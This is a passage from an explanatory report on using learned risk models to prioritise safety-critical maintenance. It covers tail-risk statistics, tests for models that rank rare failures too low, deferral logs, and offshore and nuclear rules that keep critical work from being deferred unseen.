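P(loss > x, given loss > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. When ξ is positive, very large losses follow a power law, like the one Mitchell fitted to California's fires, with α equal to 1/ξ. Fitting the tail separately avoids a problem with ordinary training, which fits the many small losses closely but can get the tail badly wrong.

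α is hard to estimate because few losses are large. With *k* losses above the threshold, the typical error in α is about α/√k. If a company has had 25 losses above $1 million and they give an α of 1.2, the typical error is about 0.24.

| α | Average loss above $1 million | Share of those losses above $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | $3.3 million | 0.13% |
| 1.20 | $6 million | 0.40% |
| 0.96 | No finite average without an upper limit | 1.2% |

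All three rows are plausible, but they differ ninefold on the losses that matter most. The method also assumes that the largest losses come from the same process as the moderate ones. That is reasonable for fires that keep spreading, but much less so for a plant whose moderate losses come from leaks and whose largest would come from an explosion.

Modelling the tail of the loss distribution better does not change the priority list if a utility uses one curve for every circuit. A remote circuit moves up only if the tail varies with something like distance from a town or exposure to wind. The modeller then needs data on large losses from each kind of place, or simulations good enough to replace that data. That may be one reason the California utilities adopted power laws for company-wide totals but not for ranking circuits.

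Extreme-value models can also estimate the probability of a failure, if crews measure its early stages. Corrosion engineers use them to estimate the deepest pit in a pipe after inspecting only part of it. In a hypothetical case, a crew measures the deepest pit in each of several patches. The depths follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for maxima, centred near 2 mm with a spread parameter of 0.3 mm. For a pipe made up of 1,000 such patches, the centre moves to

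2 + 0.3 × ln(1,000) = 4.1 mm.

If the wall is 6 mm thick, the chance that a pit has gone through it somewhere is about 1 in 600, even though no inspector has seen a hole. But if the spread is 0.4 mm instead of 0.3 mm, the chance is about 1 in 23, and a crew that has measured 20 patches could easily misjudge the spread by 0.1 mm.

### Training for the worst group or the worst years

Average error can look good while one group does badly, as it did for the untreated collapsed lungs. Worst-group training replaces the average with a maximum. It looks for the model *f* that minimizes

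the largest, over all groups *g*, of the average error in group *g*.

This kind of training requires labelled groups. A large network can also fit all the groups, and training then no longer pushes it to treat them equally. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* cites experiments by Sagawa and colleagues in which this training worked only with a penalty on large parameters.

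If the groups are types of equipment, the rare failure is almost never in the group with the highest average error. On the usual logarithmic measure, a forecast of the true failure probability has an average error of 0.50 for seals that fail one year in five, but about 0.001 for valves that fail once in 8,000 years, because "no failure" is nearly always right for the valves. Training would keep concentrating on the seals, and a model that predicted zero probability of failure for a valve group with no recorded failures would have zero error on that group.

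Grouping by outcome avoids this. A modeller could treat "valves that crews found stuck" as its own group, which had 25 members in the earlier example, and require the model to rank those valves well. However, some of them may have stuck for reasons that no sensor or record reveals, and worst-group training would keep trying to improve their ranking while making the ranking of everything else worse.

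A modeller worried about ranking dangerous manholes too low could also reverse the penalty in the New York manhole ranking, so that it grows steeply with the number of harmless manholes above each dangerous one. With a power of 4, one dangerous manhole ranked below 10,000 harmless ones would add as much to the penalty as 10,000 dangerous manholes each ranked below 1,000 harmless ones. The top tenth of the list would probably become less accurate, and one wrongly recorded fire could distort the whole list.

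Tail-value training works on losses instead of groups. If L is the loss in a year and *s* is the share of worst years that matters, such as 0.01, then

tail value = the minimum over t of { t + average[max(L − t, 0)]/s }.

The best *t* is the smallest loss among the worst years. This form lets a program adjust *t* and the schedule together, step by step, without sorting the years first. For circuit B, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $200 million fire, *t* is zero and the formula gives 0.0005 × $200 million/0.01, or $10 million, as before.

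A learned scheduler has to estimate that average from simulated years. The true value for circuit B is $10 million, but an estimate from 1,000 simulated years would be zero with no fire, $20 million with one fire and $40 million with two. As with expected loss, simulating extra fires would make the estimate more stable only if the modeller knew their true probability. In Baranowski and Bauer's simulated schedules, tail value helped only when the forecasts were fairly accurate.

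Tail values also can't be summed across jobs. One circuit like B has a tail value of $10 million, but 100 independent ones together have about $224 million, not the $1 billion that adding them would give. The scheduler therefore has to evaluate whole plans rather than score and sort individual jobs, which makes it harder to see why a particular job came last.

### A failure mode that nobody has listed

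Suppose a new seal material reacts with a cleaning fluid and makes relief valves stick, and no plant has recorded this failure and no engineer has thought of it. Weighting and resampling can't help because there are no examples to weight or resample. The model with one equation per mechanism has no equation for this one, so the combined formula gives it a probability of zero. Worst-group training has no group for it, and a curve fitted to losses from other causes may be the wrong shape for losses from this one.

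Modellers can add a term for failures from unknown causes. In the milling data, the 19 random failures would put this term at about 0.2% for every machine. Adding it makes the estimate of total risk more realistic, but because the probability is the same everywhere, it doesn't help decide which valve to test first. To make that decision, someone has to open a valve, or hear from a plant where one has stuck, and add the cause to the model.

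## Checks and rules that keep critical work from being deferred unseen

No training method can guarantee that a model will rank the relief valve correctly, so operators need other ways to find critical jobs that are ranked too low. They can test the model before planners start using it, and later inspect some of the equipment it ranks low. They can also take certain jobs out of the ranking and do them by a fixed date. Offshore and nuclear operators have used such deadlines for decades, so most of the practical experience predates learned models.

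### Testing a model before planners rely on it

As in the x-ray tests, a good overall score can hide poor results on rare cases. Suppose a plant tests a model on a year of records with 200 seal failures and four stuck valves, and finds that the model had put 180 of the seals and none of the valves in the top fifth of its list. The overall result is still 88% of failures. Reporting each failure mode separately would show that the model missed every valve. Modellers should also split the results by consequence, because a failure mode such as "pipe leak" can cover both a wet pavement and a burst trunk main.

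Splitting the results leaves few events in each group. Even if all four stuck valves had ranked in the top fifth, the model could still miss about half of such valves in the long run. A failure mode with no recorded events has no result, and modellers should show it as an empty row so that readers can see the gap.

In a *replay test*, an analyst trains the model only on the records as they stood before a past accident, then checks where it would have ranked the equipment that failed. For the North Hyde substation, the replay could start in late 2018, a few months after the oil sample, and repeat every year up to the fire. National Grid's health score would have failed this test because it left out bushings. A learned model might have used the moisture reading, or might have given it no weight because fires were so rare.

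The analyst also has to work out from the rank when the job would be done. A job ranked 450th passes if crews complete 500 jobs a quarter, but it may fail if they complete 300 and new work keeps pushing it back. The number of other items ranked as high also matters, because a model that put every transformer with an old warning near the top would pass the North Hyde replay, but crews might be unable to complete such a list.

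Replays can make a model look better than it is. If the maintenance database overwrites old entries, a "2018" record may contain later information, such as the neutral cables Con Edison fitted after serious manhole events. The model's designers also know how famous accidents happened. If they add a field for old welds because of San Bruno, a high rank for the San Bruno pipe proves little. Accidents the designers have not studied make a fairer test, but few have good enough records. A random order would put a failed asset in the top fifth one time in five, so a single pass is weak evidence, but three passes out of three would happen by luck only once in 125 attempts.

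The nearest legal duty in force in 2026 is probably the US pipeline rule of 2022, which requires gas transmission operators to check their risk results against their own and the industry's past failures. An operator that used a learned model to produce those results would presumably have to check it too. A replay would do this directly, though a looser comparison might also satisfy the rule.

*Planted jobs* can test the model on failures that have never happened. Engineers write realistic records of critical jobs, such as an overdue test on a valve in corrosive service, add them to a copy of the backlog, and check where the model ranks them. They need to agree beforehand on what counts as a correct ranking. A sensible standard is that crews would reach the job before the latest date the engineers consider safe.

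If the model misses a share *p* of such jobs, the chance that it ranks *n* of them correctly in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

With *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, that is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A model that missed 5% or more would therefore be unlikely to get all 59 right, and a perfect run gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. (With 58 jobs the chance is 5.1%, just too high.)

A fairly good model will often fail this test. One that misses 2% of critical jobs has only a 30% chance of ranking all 59 correctly. Engineers can allow one miss if they plant 93 jobs, or two misses if they plant 124, and keep the same 95% confidence. The same model's chance of passing then rises to 44% with 93 jobs and 55% with 124.

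The arithmetic also holds only if the jobs are independent and resemble real ones. Fifty-nine versions of the same valve test are closer to one planted job than to 59. If engineers instead plant five jobs for each of 12 failure modes and the model ranks all 60 correctly, it could still miss up to 45% of the jobs for any one mode. Invented equipment may combine age, material and sensor readings in ways that no real equipment does, and the model may score it oddly as a result. It is probably better to copy real records and change only the fields that a real defect would change. Even then, engineers can test only for the dangers they have thought of.

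### Looking at equipment the model ranks low

Planners can check the model's low scores by inspecting low-ranked items at random. If 1% of those items have a certain defect, the chance that *n* inspections all miss it is 0.99^n, so it takes 299 inspections to have a 95% chance of finding the defect at least once. At $250 each, the lowest price of a test hole in Flint, they would cost about $75,000.

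Finding rarer defects takes far more inspections. If only 1 in 1,000 items has the defect, 299 inspections have a 26% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance takes 2,995. Even small groups need many inspections. If five of 500 low-ranked valves are defective, crews would have to inspect 225 for a 95% chance of finding one. Missed defects also lower the odds. If 1 in 100 items is defective but inspectors notice the defect only half the time, 299 inspections have a 78% chance of finding one instead of 95%.

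An operator can get more from the same number of inspections by choosing high-consequence items more often, as long as it records each item's chance of selection. Modellers can then reweight the results and use them to correct the selective-labels problem. These inspections are added to the usual ones, so the operator doesn't have to leave a critical valve untested to collect the data.

Old deferred jobs also need to be re-inspected because the defect may have grown. When the independent monitor re-inspected 400 PG&E structures, PG&E raised the priority of five. But a repeat inspection helps only if it happens before the defect becomes dangerous. Both leaks in Jackson led to explosions well before the deadlines for their next checks. Inspectors looking for change can also miss a job that had the wrong priority from the start, as happened with PG&E's badly installed clamp. An inspector who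 grades the defect before seeing its earlier grade is more likely to notice the mistake. Crews have to test for hidden failures, such as a stuck valve, because the device looks the same every year.

### Counting what has been passed over

A deferral log records how many times each job has been deferred, how long it has waited, and who changed its date or priority. The wait should be counted from the original due date, because otherwise a job whose date keeps moving is never late. A log at North Hyde would have recorded four postponements of the same maintenance since 2021. An operator can also set a limit, such as four deferrals, at which the job goes to an engineer who must decide what to do with it.

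H2Tools, a hydrogen-safety website, offers an anonymous training case that shows what can happen without such a log. For three years, a facility reported completing more than 99% of its inspections, tests and preventive maintenance on time. An internal audit then found dozens of missing tasks, including relief valve maintenance and pressure vessel inspections. The maintenance manager had approved extensions for these tasks, some open for over a year, and the facility left extended tasks out of its completion rate.

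Leaving extended tasks out of the on-time completion rate raises it. If 1,000 tasks fall due, crews might finish 930 on time, managers might extend 65, and five might be overdue. The rate is then 99.5% (930/935) without the extended tasks and 93% (930/1,000) with them.

In the same case, about 50 relief valves failed their opening tests over five years after managers had delayed their maintenance. The failures show that managers had delayed work on valves that needed it. It is unclear whether the delay made the valves worse, because the account does not give the number of others that passed.

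The facility had also extended 65 tests of automatic shutdown systems. Engineers calculate the reliability of such a system for a particular test interval, so the calculation stops being valid when the test is late. Suppose a system develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.016 a year and must be out of action less than 1% of the time. With a test every year, it is out of action 0.8% of the time (0.016 × ½), but with a test every 18 months, this rises to 1.2%.

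A log includes only jobs that someone has raised, so it would not have helped with the bushing at North Hyde or the insulating board at Mission. Cancelling a job and raising it again can also reset the recorded length of the deferral unless the log links the two jobs.

Operators usually measure the whole backlog by the number of jobs or hours in it, and neither measures how much harm the jobs are meant to prevent. In Norway, the preventive maintenance backlog on fixed offshore facilities nearly doubled in 2025, to its highest level since 2015, according to Havtil (2026), the country's offshore safety regulator. It grew at 40 of the 77 facilities that reported hours. Yet the part critical to health, safety or the environment fell somewhat. Anyone watching only the total would have missed that fall, and in another year could miss a rise in critical work while the total shrinks.

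Backlog hours also need to be compared with total planned hours. *Major Hazard (Asset Integrity) Key Performance Indicators* (Lauder, 2012) gives the example of a 100-hour backlog, which may be acceptable if crews had 1,000 hours of work planned but is clearly not if they had 200. Oil & Gas UK, the industry trade body Lauder worked for, decided to collect total planned hours as well.

Adding up the possible losses in a backlog comes closer to measuring the danger than counting jobs does. Suppose a backlog holds 900 pump seal jobs that could each prevent a $20,000 failure, and one relief valve test that could prevent a $50 million failure. The total consequence is $68 million. If crews finish half the seal jobs, the number of jobs falls by 50% but the total consequence by only 13%. Because the total does not use failure probabilities, the valve test counts in full even if the model has badly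 underestimated the valve's chance of sticking. Ranking the same jobs by expected value and by tail value, as the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board recommended for circuits, is a related check, but both rankings depend on the model's probabilities.

The total consequence can serve as a warning, but it does not estimate risk. It counts the same explosion twice when two jobs are on the same vessel, and it adds nothing extra when two defects are tolerable separately but dangerous together. The data may also be incomplete. Havtil notes that the reported hours of outstanding repairs to surfaces, insulation and passive fire protection were lower than its own audits of some operators had indicated.

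### Work that does not compete for a place

The explosion of the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 killed 167 people and led Britain to rewrite its offshore safety law. Operators now have to list their *safety-critical elements*. According to Lauder, the law defines these as parts whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. The definition depends on what the equipment does, not how often it fails, so a relief valve belongs on the list even if none has ever stuck. Each operator also appoints an independent competent person, who checks that the list is suitable and that the equipment works.

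Being on the list did not ensure that equipment worked. Between 2004 and 2007, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspected nearly 100 offshore installations run by 33 companies in its Key Programme 3 (KP3) campaign. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reports that the plant was in poor physical condition at more than half of the sites. According to Energy Voice, only half of the deluge equipment, which supplies water to fight fires, passed a test, and backlogs of non-routine maintenance reached 26,000 hours.

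In *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, Powell (2008), the head of HSE's offshore division, reported that most senior managers looked at backlogs and deferrals, which gave only a limited picture of whether safety-critical equipment worked. Some companies used the same vague performance standard for different systems, so nobody could show whether the equipment met it. A planner can write a specific standard, such as a valve's maximum closing time, on the work order, and a technician can test the valve against it. Operators also too rarely tested whole systems, from the sensor to the valve it controls. Testing the parts separately can miss a fault in the connection between them.

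Powell also warned that manipulating more data without engineering knowledge to support it could give managers a false sense of safety. The warning predates today's learned models but applies equally to them.

**Fixed test intervals** suit hidden failures. Norwegian operators report their results every year, and Havtil gives these averages for 2025:

| Protective device | Facilities that ran tests | Average tests per facility | Average share of tests failed | Industry limit |
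|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 73 | 452 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Relief valves | 71 | 71 | 2.5% | 4% |
| Blowdown valves, which release gas in an emergency | 65 | 50 | 1.4% | 1% |
| Riser emergency shutdown valves, closing test | 70 | 12 | 1.3% | 1% |
| Deluge valves | 73 | 27 | 1.2% | 1% |

Test records include near misses that a failure log lacks. Norwegian facilities ran about 5,000 relief valve tests in 2025. The average failure rate was five times the rate in the earlier relief valve example, though a valve can fail a test without being completely stuck.

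However, one facility's results for one year are a poor guide to its true failure rate. Fourteen facilities exceeded the limit for relief valves. If every facility had run 71 tests and had the same true failure rate of 2.5%, chance alone would have put about 19 of them over the limit. A model that ranked facilities by those annual results would be ranking mostly noise, so it should pool several years of results or shrink each facility's result towards the average.

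**Latest dates** limit how long a wrong score can delay a job. They also make a shortage of crews visible, though they don't fix it. According to Havtil, several Norwegian facilities missed their own dates for critical preventive maintenance in 2025. The rule therefore needs a required response to a missed date, such as shutting the equipment down, taking another precaution or raising the job's priority, as PG&E does with overdue X tags.

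**Named approval** makes deferrals visible by requiring a named person to sign for each deferral of critical work after an engineer has assessed the risk. In the H2Tools case, though, a named manager had signed every extension. The facility responded by limiting how long an extension could last and requiring the plant manager's approval for some types of equipment. An approver also may not know what others have signed elsewhere on the site, so they should see the other open deferrals that affect the same hazard.

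HSE reached a similar view in its 2009 review of KP3. It welcomed the role senior engineers, known as technical authorities, now played in deferrals. But it wanted companies to repair faulty safety-critical equipment promptly and avoid "undue reliance on operational risk assessment and deferral management systems", according to Energy Voice (2009).

Deferred safety-critical work in British waters rose from 700 hours per installation in 2009 to nearly 4,000 in 2014, according to Offshore Engineer's *Tackling the backlog*. When the rise began, Lauder suggested that it might be welcome, since an assessed deferral is better than a late job. But overdue planned maintenance also rose, from 500 hours to 2,200, so approved deferrals were not just replacing late jobs.

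### The nuclear maintenance rule

NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2012) describes a rule for US nuclear plants that focuses on whether equipment performs. A plant must set goals for its equipment in proportion to the equipment's importance for safety, monitor the equipment against those goals, and take corrective action when it falls short. The plant can stop monitoring against goals if it demonstrates that preventive maintenance keeps the equipment able to do its job. At least every 24 months, the plant must review its monitoring and maintenance, considering industry-wide experience where practical.

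Under the guidance, a plant can monitor a pump of low safety significance that runs all the time through plant-wide measures, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. But it has to monitor standby equipment of low significance as closely as equipment of high significance. This makes sense because failures of standby equipment are often hidden.

The NRC's maintenance rule would not stop a plant from using a learned model to order its work, but if the ranking is bad, the plant should eventually find equipment missing its goals. How soon depends on how often the plant tests that equipment. The NRC declined to define how quickly "timely" action must follow, to leave plants some flexibility. The rule took full effect in 1996 and was not designed for learned models. A July 2026 proposal would change much of US reactor licensing, but Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*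 lists no change to the maintenance rule among the proposal's main measures.

### Objections to fixed rules

Fixed rules make crews spend time on equipment that is in good order. An undated case study from Lloyd's Register, which sells advice on reducing maintenance, describes a customer whose seven North Sea assets needed 390,000 hours of planned maintenance a year, the work of 180 full-time staff. *Offshore Maintenance in the UK North Sea* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, argues that "over-compliance" and reactive routines have reduced productivity and increased exposure. Both firms have something to sell, but the complaint is reasonable, because every unnecessary offshore job puts someone on a platform and takes time from another job.

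Whether a test is worth its cost depends on the equipment. In the relief valve example, testing every year instead of every four years lowers the expected loss from $25,000 to $6,250 a year and adds an average of 0.75 tests a year. The change pays for itself if a test costs less than $25,000. If the consequence were a hundred times smaller, a test would have to cost less than $250, and a fixed annual interval would probably waste money.

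Test records can also justify a longer test interval. Norwegian fire detectors fail 0.2% of their tests, a fifth of the permitted share, so operators might be able to test them less often. Changing the interval for the whole group is safer than letting a model move each test separately, because engineers make one decision and can reverse it if failures rise. After KP3, HSE's Ian Whewell said companies could improve significantly without major capital spending, through better planning, training and clear test standards (Izundu, 2007, *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure*).

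A more serious objection is that maintenance can cause failures, as some airline overhauls and PG&E's badly installed clamp did. Testing a device can also leave the plant unprotected for a few hours. The nuclear rule requires plants to balance preventing failures against the time equipment spends out of service, and to assess and manage any increase in risk before they start maintenance. The NRC added the second requirement in 1999, after inspectors found that plants had sometimes skipped the assessment, even when the work raised risk significantly.

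The trade-off can be calculated. Take the relief valve, which sticks at a rate of 0.005 a year. Suppose each test takes the valve out of service for eight hours while the vessel stays in use, and that one test in 1,000 leaves the valve disabled until the next test. The share of time without protection is then

0.005 × T/2 + (8 hours)/T + 0.001,

where T is the time between tests.

| Time between tests | Stuck without anyone knowing | Out of service for the test | Disabled by a mistake | Total |
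|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02% | 1.10% | 0.10% | 1.22% |
| 6 months | 0.13% | 0.18% | 0.10% | 0.41% |
| 1 year | 0.25% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.44% |
| 4 years | 1.00% | 0.02% | 0.10% | 1.12% |

Monthly testing is slightly worse than testing every four years, and any interval from six months to a year is much better than either. The objection therefore holds for excessive testing, but it doesn't justify leaving a test undone for years. Frequent tests look better if crews can do them while the vessel is shut down, because the out-of-service column no longer applies, and worse if each test also wears the valve.

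Lists of critical equipment can be incomplete. A high-priority finding in the BC Oil and Gas Commission's *2021 Pipelines and Facilities Integrity Management Program Audit Summary* (2021) was that companies in British Columbia needed to bring all relevant equipment into their programmes, including tanks, flares, instruments and controls. In Norway, Havtil (2025) audited Equinor's maintenance and found a breach of the rules on classifying equipment. Equipment that seems unimportant can also matter because of what it supports. KP3 found that companies poorly understood how faults in other systems could affect the control of a major accident. A learned model might help by flagging unlisted equipment that often appears in reports of serious incidents, with an engineer deciding whether to add it.

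Lists can also grow too long, because adding an item is easier to defend than removing one. If the listed work takes more hours than the crews have, planners must rank the list itself, and rare, high-consequence work can again be deferred. The nuclear rule avoids some of this problem. It covers safety systems and equipment that could disable one or trip the reactor, but it lets plants monitor some of that equipment less closely than the rest. Operators elsewhere could keep a broad list and reserve deadlines and senior approval for equipment whose failure could kill people. Removing an item from that group should require the same approval from a named person as deferring its maintenance.

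### Evidence from results

KP3 has the clearest record of change. By 2009, companies had dealt with all the problems that HSE had rated red, its most serious grade, according to SHP. The most serious findings by independent checkers in the industry's reporting scheme fell from 35 in the first quarter of 2009 to seven in the last quarter of 2011, across more than 200 installations. Reported leaks of oil and gas fell from 187 to 126 over about two years. These figures come from Lauder, who still found it hard to say with certainty how effective the scheme had been. Inspection, publicity, new spending and a separate campaign against leaks happened at around the same time, so the improvement is evidence for the whole effort more than for any one rule.

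The improvement in the backlog did not last. By 2014, outstanding safety-critical work averaged 8,900 hours per installation, according to Offshore Engineer. The backlog peaked in the third quarter of 2021, during the pandemic, according to Energy Voice. In December 2022, EnQuest's Magnus platform alone had 17,800 hours outstanding, more than half of them for deferred work on explosion-protected electrical equipment, according to HSE letters reported by The Press and Journal (2023). *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), from the industry body OEUK, reports that backlog hours fell again in 2024 and that Britain had no major offshore oil or gas release for a fifth year running.

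Five years without a major release, some of them with a very large backlog, could mean that much of the deferred work was not urgent, that other protective devices worked, or that the industry was lucky. Norwegian figures are similarly ambiguous. Near misses with the potential for a major accident fell from 120 in 2002 to between 30 and 40 a year recently, while outstanding repairs have tended to increase since 2019. According to Havtil, more than 40% of workers in the Norwegian industry believe that inadequate maintenance has made their workplace less safe. This is an opinion, but the workers see equipment that the records may not describe.

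There is less evidence for the other checks. Test digs in Flint show that sampling outside the expected trouble spots can improve a model's data, and PG&E's re-inspections found jobs that needed a higher priority. Replay tests, planted jobs, totals of consequence and the choice of who should sign a deferral are based on statistical reasoning and engineering judgement.

A check that works can become hard to defend because it stops finding much. In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that cut its baseline inspection hours by 38%, partly because some areas took a lot of inspectors' time and produced very few findings. It attributed the low number of findings to better plant performance and said the changes would not weaken its oversight. The NRC may well be right, but few findings can also result from the inspections themselves, just as a clean failure record can result from maintenance. A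 regulator or plant that cuts back a check could keep inspecting a small random sample, large enough to detect a rise in findings.
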